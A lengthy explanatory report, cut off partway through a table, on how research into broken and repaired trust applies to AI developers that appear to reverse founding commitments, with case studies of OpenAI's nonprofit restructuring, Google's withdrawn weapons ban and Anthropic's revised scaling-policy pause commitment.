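# How public trust in AI developers responds when founding commitments appear to be reversed

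## What it means to trust a company, and to lose and regain that trust

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Several won early goodwill with public promises about safety, profit or military use, and have since changed those promises in ways many people see as going back on them. Outsiders can rarely check what a developer's models can do or how carefully its staff test them, so they have to decide how far to take the company's word. A promise the company seems to have dropped is one of the few pieces of evidence they have.

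Psychologists and management scholars have studied broken trust for about four decades, mostly in subjects other than AI developers, such as job applicants, strangers in money games, banks, and an engineering company that paid bribes. Their concepts fit AI developers reasonably well, but their measurements are less certain to apply. An effect found among business students judging a fictional accountant may be larger, smaller or absent when the public judges a real company in the news.

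### Trust and its three grounds

In this research, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to act well. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, add that this willingness must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". A programmer who runs a chatbot's code without reading it is trusting the company behind the chatbot, whereas one who reads every line first is relying on her own checking.

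Mayer and colleagues traced trust between people inside an organisation to beliefs about the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. In 2009 Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, adapted these three beliefs to whole organisations. Ability then means the collective skill to do the job reliably, which for an AI developer includes finding a model's dangerous flaws before release. Benevolence means real care for the people the organisation affects, beyond what profit requires. Integrity means that the organisation holds to principles the person judging it finds acceptable, and does what it said it would do.

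Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, a firm has integrity only if it follows principles that the person judging it finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle. People can also differ in how they judge a developer that keeps a promise to refuse military work, and those who see nothing wrong with such work may give the developer little moral credit.

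People can trust a company on one of the three grounds but not on another. Someone may think a developer is brilliant at building software but doubt that it would admit to a dangerous fault. Mayer and colleagues therefore argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" When pollsters ask only whether people trust a company, they combine several such judgments into one number.

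Trust also differs from trustworthiness, liking and predictability. Trustworthiness is a quality of the company, while trust is an attitude that some people adopt more readily than others, so a fall in trust doesn't prove that a company has become worse. Liking a brand differs from trusting it because a person can enjoy a company's style with nothing at stake. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. An employee may be able to predict that their boss will punish them for reporting bad news, and keep quiet for that reason.

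Of the concepts related to trust, use is the hardest to separate from it, but a developer can lose a good deal of trust and still keep its customers. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people take a risk on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so a person who asks a chatbot only for recipes needs very little trust to keep using it. People also cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives, for example because their employer chose the software.

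### One act, two readings

Researchers distinguish breaches of trust that damage belief in a company's competence from those that damage belief in its integrity. People attribute a competence violation to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation to a lack of principle or honesty. The same act can be either, depending on why people believe it happened.

An accountant who understates a client's capital gains on a tax return may have made a mistake because she did not know the tax code well enough, or she may have cheated by understating them on purpose. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, built an experiment on this example, using filmed job interviews in which a recruiter confronts an applicant with one accusation or the other. In a pilot with 71 undergraduates, each accusation lowered trust in the applicant, although the recruiter had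 only hearsay to go on. Each also lowered ratings of both her competence and her integrity. Kim and colleagues suspected that this was because they had stopped the tape straight after the accusation, which left viewers free to imagine the rest. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the two kinds of violation as entirely separate.

Context can change how people interpret an act, or clear the actor of blame. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager whose decision contradicts her earlier ones. Her staff question her integrity until they learn that her superiors ordered the decision. A developer that explains a dropped commitment by pointing to its competitors or the law is asking the public to judge it in a similar way.

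### Why one bad act can outweigh many good ones

The distinction matters because people learn about honesty and skill in different ways. Kim and colleagues explain that most people assume an honest person will not cheat even when she could get away with it, while a dishonest person will cheat or behave well depending on which benefits her. Fraud is therefore stronger evidence of a person's character than honest conduct, which either type might show. With skill, people assume that experts sometimes fail but that an incompetent person cannot produce expert work, so a single success reveals more than a single failure.

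As a made-up example, suppose half of all accountants are honest. Honest accountants file truthful returns 99 times in 100, and dishonest ones do so 80 times in 100, because cheating is often not worth the trouble. One truthful return raises the probability that an accountant is honest from 50% to about 55%. One deliberately false return lowers it from 50% to about 5%, and it would then take about fourteen truthful returns in a row to bring it back to about 50%. Now suppose half of all accountants are skilled, and skilled accountants solve a very hard case 60 times in 100, while unskilled ones do so 2 times in 100. One success raises the probability that an accountant is skilled from 50% to 97%, while one failure lowers it from 50% to only 29%.

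Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov argue in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* that people give more weight to behaviour they believe to be rare, whether they are judging morality or ability. Serious wrongdoing and great skill are both rare, so both weigh heavily. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews literature with a somewhat different account, in which observers put good behaviour down to social pressure and bad behaviour down to character, because society rewards helpful conduct and discourages harm. Either account would explain why years of kept promises might earn a developer only modest credit, since even a company willing to break its promises for profit would have kept them while doing so cost it little.

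The damage may also spread beyond integrity. Across four experiments with 1,418 participants in total, *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) examined how judgments of morality and ability affect each other. Immoral acts lowered people's estimates of ability more than inept acts lowered their estimates of morality.

Not every study finds this asymmetry. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) had students at Lund University rate eight imaginary neighbours, updating their ratings after each new small fact. On a scale from 0 to 100, neighbours who were mostly kind gained 19 points for warmth and neighbours who were mostly unkind lost 22, a gap that could easily be chance. For competence, the gain was 18 points and the loss was 20, so the expected advantage for good news did not appear either. However, warmth is broader than honesty,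 and the acts were mild, such as arriving late for a meeting and falsely blaming the bus. Decent people do tell that sort of lie, and observers who know this should learn little from it. The asymmetry is therefore safest to assume for grave and unusual breaches. How far it applies to a developer would depend on whether people see the dropped promise as a betrayal or as the kind of thing companies do.

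### What counts as repair

Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, define trust repair as any increase in trust above its level just after the breach, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. If 60% of people trusted a company before a scandal, 30% just after it and 40% a year later, the company has repaired some trust but is still 20 points short of complete repair. Applying these definitions requires all three measurements, and many experiments include fewer. For example, Kim and colleagues measured trust in their main experiment only after the applicant had answered the accusation. Their results show which answer worked better, but not how much of the lost trust it restored.

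Whether trust can be completely repaired remains an open question. Sharma observes in *Can You Put Humpty Together Again?* that the saying that broken trust can never be fully mended is more a philosophical claim than an empirical one. In the best-known laboratory test, reported in *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) found that a run of trustworthy actions could restore trust after selfish behaviour, but that trust never fully recovered when the same behaviour followed a false assurance.

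Sharma and colleagues group the ways of repairing trust by mechanism. Attributional repair uses explanations, denials and apologies to change the audience's beliefs about why the breach happened and what it reveals about the offender. An apology tends to help more after a competence violation than after an integrity violation. Social-equilibrium repair restores the balance between offender and victim through penance, punishment or compensation. Structural repair uses rules, monitoring or outside control to make another breach harder. A new promise fits none of the three neatly, because it concerns future conduct but requires no sacrifice from the company and does not constrain it.

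For organisations, Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015), in *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions*, expand the list to six mechanisms. Three roughly match those of Sharma and colleagues: establishing what went wrong, restoring the relationship, and imposing controls. The others are building an ethical culture, making the organisation's decisions transparent, and drawing on the trust people already have in someone else. Siemens, the German engineering company, tried the last of these after its bribery scandal by appointing a co-founder of the anti-corruption group Transparency International as an adviser. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is enough.

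### Whose trust

A company's audiences have different things to lose and different evidence to judge it by. The general public knows AI developers largely through headlines, and cannot avoid the effects of powerful AI by not buying it. Users learn about a developer's ability from using its product, but hardly anything about its integrity. Expert observers, such as researchers, journalists and campaign group staff, compare successive versions of a developer's policy documents, so they may react to a deleted sentence that other people haven't heard about.

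Employees differ from outsiders because they have a long history with the organisation and inside information about its conduct, as Gillespie and Dietz point out, and their identity and job security are tied to it. Harm to outsiders can also shake employees' trust, because it shows what their employer is capable of. The same remedy can affect the two groups differently. Siemens imposed strict new internal rules after the scandal. According to research summarised by Bachmann and colleagues, the rules helped to win back outsiders but caused trouble among employees, who found that they had lost flexibility in dealing with customers and suppliers.

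Gillespie and Dietz give further reasons for caution in applying findings about trust between individuals to organisations. In a company, many people contribute to a failure, outsiders join the dispute, and a single statement rarely settles it, whereas in laboratory experiments two people settle the dispute in private and the offender knows what he did.

### How the studies work

**Scenario experiments** ask people to read or watch a story and say how they would respond. The researcher prepares versions that differ in one or two details and assigns them at random, so that any difference in the answers must come, apart from chance, from those details. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. Each watched one of four films, which paired one of the two accusations with either an apology or a denial. The weakness of this method is that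 participants have lost nothing and know the offender for only a few minutes. A comparison group is also essential, because trust can change without any repair. In *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?*, trust rose slightly on the second measurement even among participants who had received no repair.

Trust games measure trust by whether people will risk money on a partner, rather than by asking their opinions. In the version that Schweitzer and colleagues used, a player receives $6 and can keep it or pass it to a partner. If the player passes it, the $6 becomes $18, and the partner decides how much to send back. If the partner returns $9, each has $9, but if the partner returns nothing, the partner has $18 and the player has zero. Passing therefore risks $6 to gain $3. If the partner will return either $9 or nothing, passing pays on average only when the chance of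 getting the $9 is above two in three. Schweitzer and colleagues fixed the partner's conduct in advance, with nothing returned in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one, and tracked how willing players were to pass the money in each round.

Players in these games are more generous than narrow self-interest predicts. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes the original 1995 game, in which each player started with $10. Of the 32 first movers, 30 sent money to an anonymous stranger. The average sent across all 32 was $5.16, and they got back about 50 cents less than that. Later studies found a similar average loss. Ashraf and colleagues, in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006), reason that people who saw the game purely as an investment would not keep sending money at a loss. Some of what looks like trust may therefore be kindness.

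In **conjoint survey experiments**, respondents repeatedly choose between two profiles shown side by side. The profiles might describe imaginary AI developers that differ in who sits on the board, whether outsiders inspect their models and whether they have broken a promise. A computer picks each feature at random, so the researcher can estimate how much a broken promise alone shifts people's choices, averaged over the other features. The method can test many features at once, but it also shows people details they might never notice in real life.

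**Field experiments** change something real for randomly chosen people and record what they then think or do. They come closest to the real situation but are the hardest to run on this subject, because researchers cannot randomly assign a company to break its word. The nearest substitute is often a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that the researcher did not form at random. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months while their firm introduced a performance appraisal system that staff found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose because employees' views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity improved.

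## Which changes count as breaking a founding promise

A founding commitment is a public promise about how a developer will always behave, made at its start or as a basis for its reputation. Most changes of plan break no such promise, but critics don't always make this distinction. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list kept by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what AI executives said with what they did later. According to one entry, OpenAI presented itself as a nonprofit so that it could "stay accountable to humanity as a whole", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told shareholders it might become a for-profit corporation. According to another, Altman used to warn of "lights out for all of us" and now expects advanced AI to change the world less than people think. Of these two changes, only giving up nonprofit status would break a promise, even if one suspects Altman's motives for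 making a milder prediction.

### Promises and things that resemble them

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen. If it turns out wrong, people may doubt the speaker's competence, but they have no reason to doubt the speaker's honesty unless the speaker never believed it. Someone who states an aspiration names a goal and promises, at most, to try to reach it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its models, provides for a list of safety targets that Anthropic calls "public goals" and expressly not "hard commitments". Missing one of them would be embarrassing, but it would not break a promise.

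An ordinary policy describes how a company behaves for now. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full safety tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well. Few people outside the company would feel betrayed by that change. A legal duty binds a company whether or not it promised anything, and someone has the power to enforce it. The categories can overlap. OpenAI's nonprofit purpose was both a public promise and a legal condition of being a charity. Anthropic's scaling policy, however, has been voluntary from the start.

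Wording often shows which of these a company meant. When Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of the policy, it noted that its internal predictions of what new models could do "are not hard commitments". In the same document, it said it expected the safety requirements for its next class of models to be "difficult, binding constraints". When a company labels one item as non-binding, it encourages readers to treat the rest as binding.

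### How a promise changes

In an **open repeal**, the developer withdraws a promise and admits it. In a **reinterpretation**, it keeps the words, or the name of an arrangement, but changes what they mean in practice. **Gradual drift** is a series of small amendments, none large enough to cause controversy. In an **amendment under a procedure announced in advance**, the developer uses a right to revise that it published along with the promise. Such a procedure sets out who may change the text and how, but doesn't limit how much they change, so a board can follow the rules exactly and still repeal the one sentence people cared about.

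Gradual drift is the hardest kind of change to object to, because it has no obvious date. The changelog for Anthropic's safety policy records some examples. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced several detailed safety requirements with general standards. Under the new version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards and instead became a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it decided that ASL-3, its stricter security standard, need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its public version history. It gave a reason for each change, and some changes made the policy stricter,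 such as the threshold version 2.0 added for models that speed up AI research. But by the time Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, several of the precise commitments it made in 2023 were already gone.

### OpenAI and the nonprofit

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. It aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and its founders gave this freedom as a reason to expect it to behave well.

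In its first big change, OpenAI reinterpreted what it meant to be a nonprofit venture. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, at a hundred times their stake for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI could still call itself a nonprofit venture, but the phrase now meant a charity in charge of a business with limited profits.

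On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed a change that was closer to a repeal of its founding promise. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure.

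OpenAI retreated on 5 May 2025, announcing that it would "continue to be overseen and controlled by" its nonprofit. It credited conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring it completed on 28 October 2025 kept this arrangement on paper. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and owns about 26% of it, slightly less than Microsoft. OpenAI no longer caps investors' returns. Altman had argued in May that the cap made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate the field, but not among many strong competitors.

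Whether OpenAI kept its founding promise depends on which part of it people cared about. Those who cared about control can point out that the nonprofit still appoints the board, but those who cared about the wording on financial return will find it hard to reconcile with uncapped returns for shareholders.

American charities state their mission in their public tax returns, and OpenAI's statement changed between 2023 and 2024. In its return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Most comment on the change concerned the missing "safely". But OpenAI had used the shorter wording since 2018 in its Charter, a statement of principles that discusses safety at length elsewhere, so the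 new filing is weak evidence that the company cares less about safety than it did. The deletion of the words about financial return matters more, because they date from the founding announcement and no longer describe the company. OpenAI announced neither deletion. A change that outsiders have to find by comparing tax returns should be classed as drift, even when it removes founding text.

### Google and weapons

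Google was already twenty years old when it published its AI principles in June 2018, so they count as a founding commitment only because the company built part of its reputation in AI on them. Thousands of employees had protested that year against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called them "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions, but he also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

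On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles and removed the list. The new text commits the company to appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead it, and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". The post presented the new principles without discussing the deleted list, leaving journalists to point out the deletion.

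The new text also makes it harder for outsiders to show a breach. Under the old list, a single fact could be enough, such as Google having built a weapon. Now outsiders have to judge whether oversight was appropriate, and Google can always argue that it was. Google did say in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach, but that gave little warning that it might drop a flat ban. An employee who stayed because of the ban could reasonably feel misled, although Google had never promised to keep the list forever.

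### Anthropic and the pause

The Anthropic case is the best documented of the three and the most disputed. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 19 September 2023, set out levels of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to apply the safeguards they required. Scaling here means making models more capable. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

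In a footnote on how to measure a model's risk, the company also argued that rivals' dangerous models do "not mean it is acceptable" for its own to pose a catastrophic risk, since otherwise companies would race to the bottom. It allowed for a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

By May 2025, after the second major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, but the exception had grown. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to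 act.

In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic lists safety measures that it says the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay its own work in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. If all its serious competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until it matches them.

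Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. It argues that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in the post announcing the change that tests of dangerous capabilities were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a company might not be able to reach the highest levels of security alone.

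Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors were lax. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors raise theirs or if it is well ahead of them. Existing safeguards did not change, so the loss of protection concerns future models.

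### The case that this was a breach

The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's own text. In version 3.0, the company describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce its models' risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This reads as an unconditional promise, and the 2023 footnote supports that reading. Anthropic had also told the British government, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

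Staff spoke in similar terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, reprints an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy.

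People may have acted on such assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, accused Anthropic of using the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some role in recruitment but rejected the claim about regulation, saying the company had hoped its example would lead to laws. He also conceded that Anthropic's early text and many of its employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement".

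### The case that this was a legitimate revision

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed for amendments. It required the board of directors to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that a completely new kind of policy was bound to need large changes. He led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, so he isn't a neutral witness. However, he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later undo, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

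He also argues that the old promise had begun to distort the company's judgment. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, at enormous cost, so he felt heavy pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow.

Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by comparing three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's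 chief science officer, went further and denied in an interview with *TIME* that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

### Weighing the dispute

Kaplan's denial is hard to accept, because the new text drops the old one's central commitment. The appeal to the amendment procedure is a better argument, but a limited one. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, and removing the duty to pause is a much larger change. Karnofsky also writes that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if rivals did not match them. Williams and Freund point out that version 1.0 gave this warning only for the extreme emergency. Even the broader 2024 exception covered cases where a rival had already crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as letting Anthropic cross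 first.

There is less evidence that people relied on the promise than the anger suggests. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky granted that this was probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics anyone had offered about who promised what and who acted on it. Hubinger says he was defending the clarity of the thresholds and never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. Habryka finds that distinction meaningless, because he thinks a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself. Karnofsky answers that changing this one took about a year of effort.

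Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, which he believes was unworkable from the start. A company can be wise to drop a promise and still have broken it, and most arguments for version 3.0 are only about whether dropping it was wise. Whether the change counts as a breach depends on when a person relied on the promise. Someone who joined Anthropic or supported it in late 2023 had a plain promise with a narrow exception, and has good grounds for calling the rewrite a breach. Someone who read the policy carefully in 2025 had fair warning that competition might loosen it, but not that Anthropic would drop the pause in advance, as it did in version 3.0, where it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

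Later events complicate this answer but do not change it. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still current in early December, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January.

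Mowshowitz had written in the spring that a long and costly pause would prove him wrong about the company. A six-week pause is short, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Even a much longer delay would be Anthropic's choice at the time. In its 2023 promise, the company had told outsiders in advance when it would have to stop, so that they could object if it did not.

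### What a court can settle

Only one of these disputes reached a trial. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was among its early donors, sued the company and its leaders, arguing that they had used a charity for private gain. In May 2026 his claims failed because he had filed them too late, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

Whether a lawsuit meets a legal time limit depends on when the person suing learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. A defendant can therefore win on that point without showing that it kept its word. Neither the lawsuit nor its result proves whether OpenAI honoured its founding promise.

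Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI had been honest. Courts decide whether someone broke an enforceable duty, while the public judges a company's honesty and can do so after the deadline for suing has passed. Most of the people to whom OpenAI addressed its promise could not have sued over it anyway. The company promised to benefit humanity, but protecting a charity's purpose falls mainly to state attorneys general. They negotiated over the 2025 restructuring and let it go ahead, which shows that it satisfied them as regulators. People also form opinions long before any verdict. In Kim and colleagues' tax accountant experiment, an accusation based on hearsay was enough to lower trust in the accountant. A trial spreads accusations widely, and dismissing a case because it was filed too late gives the public little reason to discard them.

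### A test for new cases

Four questions help to sort a real breach from an ordinary change of plan.

1. **What did the company promise?** Find the original sentence. Check whether it states a duty, a goal or a prediction, and whether a single fact could show that the company had broken it.
2. **To whom?** A pledge to employees in the middle of a protest, or to a government deciding whether to legislate, carries more weight than a slogan on a website.
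3. **With what right to amend?** Look for a procedure published at the time of the promise, and for any hint of how large the changes might be. A right that the company added later doesn't help against people who had already relied on the promise.
4. **Who relied on it?** Look for people who took a job, gave money, or held back from criticism or regulation because of it, and ask what evidence they can show.

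A small change at Anthropic illustrates the test. In February 2026 the company promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. The original promise was a definite duty, so a single fact could show a breach. Anthropic made it mainly to its staff, but outsiders also had an interest, because employees who see the full report can object if the public version hides too much. The company had reserved the right to amend the policy and recorded the change openly. Nobody appears to have made an important decision because of the wider circulation. This is an ordinary policy that Anthropic amended under its own rules, though it would become more worrying if the number of employees with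 full access kept falling.

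## Why reversing a moral promise costs more than changing an ordinary policy

Anthropic had presented its promise to pause as a matter of principle, so dropping it was a different kind of change from reducing the number of employees who see its full risk reports, which was a change to a working rule. Psychologists have found that audiences punish a change of principle more than a change of practical policy, mostly in experiments that used stories about politicians. They disagree about why, and the answer affects what a developer could do to limit the damage, such as whether it helps to warn people in advance. None of these experiments used an AI developer, so applying them to one is an inference.

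### Leaders who change their moral minds

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, reported 15 online experiments with more than 5,500 participants. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one that shows the basic design. Nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a moral reason for the position ("it's a matter of justice"), and others read a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides for a moral or practical reason, and then rated the politician again.

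In research by Kreps and colleagues, participants rated politicians who had abandoned a moral position as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had abandoned a practical one, and no more courageous. The researchers had thought that audiences might see hypocrisy, courage, or whichever of the two suited their own opinion on the issue. Even people who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy, though slightly less of it. Oliver Habryka reacted similarly to Anthropic's rewrite, agreeing that the old policy had to go but still holding the broken assurances against the company.

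The pattern also appeared in stories about business, including one about a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system. These stories are a little closer to the case of AI developers, although participants were still judging one person, not an organisation. Several of the 15 experiments found no significant effect on their own. Fradera describes the pooled effect as modest, and a single experiment can easily miss an effect of that size. The effect could be even smaller outside the laboratory, where few people see the old and new statements side by side.

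Leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first, Kreps says in an article by Brooke Adams for the University of Utah. They face a penalty only if they change course, so a leader who expects to keep a promise has good reason to describe it in moral terms.

Kreps and colleagues looked for ways to soften the reaction and found some evidence for two. A leader could credit a personally transforming experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, or point to outside circumstances. Both explanations made the leader look more courageous, but not less hypocritical. According to Adams, outside circumstances helped less than a transforming experience. A company would struggle to credit a transforming experience because it has no personal life. Its chief executive might describe a change of heart, but the public would have to believe that this was the real reason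 for the decision.

### Broken principle or simple surprise

Kreps and colleagues attribute the penalty to a belief that people ought to keep moral commitments. Teeny, Lanzalotta and Petty proposed a simpler explanation in 2023. They argue that people expect moral views to be hard to change, so a reversal surprises them more, and the surprise makes them judge it more harshly.

Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes experiments on this question. In one, participants read about Cody, who opposed the death penalty either because it was wrong or because it was expensive, and then voted for it. Participants found him more hypocritical when his objection was moral, but they were also more surprised by his vote. In another, a man who had praised chocolate ice cream served vanilla at a party. Participants found him more hypocritical if he had passionately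 advocated chocolate than if he had mildly preferred it, even though the preference was not a moral one.

The researchers also reduced the surprise directly. In one experiment, a man who had opposed the death penalty later voted for it. Participants found him less hypocritical if they were told that, before voting, he had ended up by accident at an event where speakers made the moral case for the death penalty. In another experiment, people were more lenient towards a member of an invented historical culture when they believed that its members changed their moral views all the time.

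*Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength and attitude moralization* (Vaughan-Johnston, 2023) compared moral views with views that were merely strong. It used trivial subjects, such as eating sweets, that carry no moral weight themselves. In the second experiment, 260 people rated hypocrisy on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who ate sweets scored 12 if he had expressed no opinion about them and 63 if he had said he disliked them. He scored 76 if he had called his dislike certain and central to his identity but not a moral matter, and 79 if he had called eating sweets morally wrong. The gap between 76 and 79 could be chance, so most of the penalty seems to come from how firmly people state a view.

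Going against a moral view may still provoke some dislike of its own. Surprise and a sense that the person was inauthentic could explain why participants disliked people who went against a view they had held with certainty or found deeply personal, but these left much of the dislike of people who went against a moral view unexplained. In a third experiment, with 434 people, Vaughan-Johnston asked half the participants to spend a minute thinking about circumstances that might have led a man called Kevin to eat sweets, which went against his earlier view. This made Kevin look less hypocritical when that view had been strong but not moral, and made no clear difference when it had been moral. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the overall test was not significant and the narrower one only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.049).

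The contrast may arise because participants assumed the moral Kevin wanted everyone else to follow his rule. In *What Makes Hypocrisy?*, Laurent and Clark similarly found that people saw the most hypocrisy in those who had publicly imposed their views on others. A developer that urged its rivals or governments to adopt its own standard might therefore be judged more harshly for reversing it than one that had quietly limited only itself.

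Both explanations predict that a developer known for its principles will lose trust if it reverses a moral promise, but they differ on what would reduce the loss. If people react mainly to the surprise, the company can limit the damage by saying early on that a promise may change, or by publishing the evidence against the promise well before dropping it. Breaking a firm promise with no moral content, such as a promise never to raise a price, should then damage trust almost as much. If people are mainly defending a moral duty, warnings should help less, and even people who expected the change would be angry.

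The evidence suggests that surprise is the larger part of the explanation, but this is of limited use to developers because a warning reduces surprise only among people who know about it. Google said in 2018 that it might adapt its AI principles, but many people who later read that it had dropped its ban on weapons work had probably never seen that statement. A company can also make its reversals less surprising by breaking its promises often, but a milder reaction would then show only that people had stopped expecting much from it.

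### When the offender is a nonprofit

OpenAI asked for trust as a nonprofit, so its history also raises the question of how the public treats a nonprofit that behaves badly. *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) sets out two rival predictions. People may expect more of a nonprofit and so feel more let down, or its good name may earn it the benefit of the doubt.

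In three experiments with 1,372 usable responses in total, Hornsey and colleagues told Americans about an online fashion shop called GlobalDress, which participants believed was real. Some read that it was an ordinary business, and others that it was a nonprofit. All participants rated their trust in the shop on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after learning of the same offence.

| Offence | Type of organisation | Trust before | Trust after | Fall |
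|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive guilty of fraud | Nonprofit | 5.62 | 2.14 | 3.48 |
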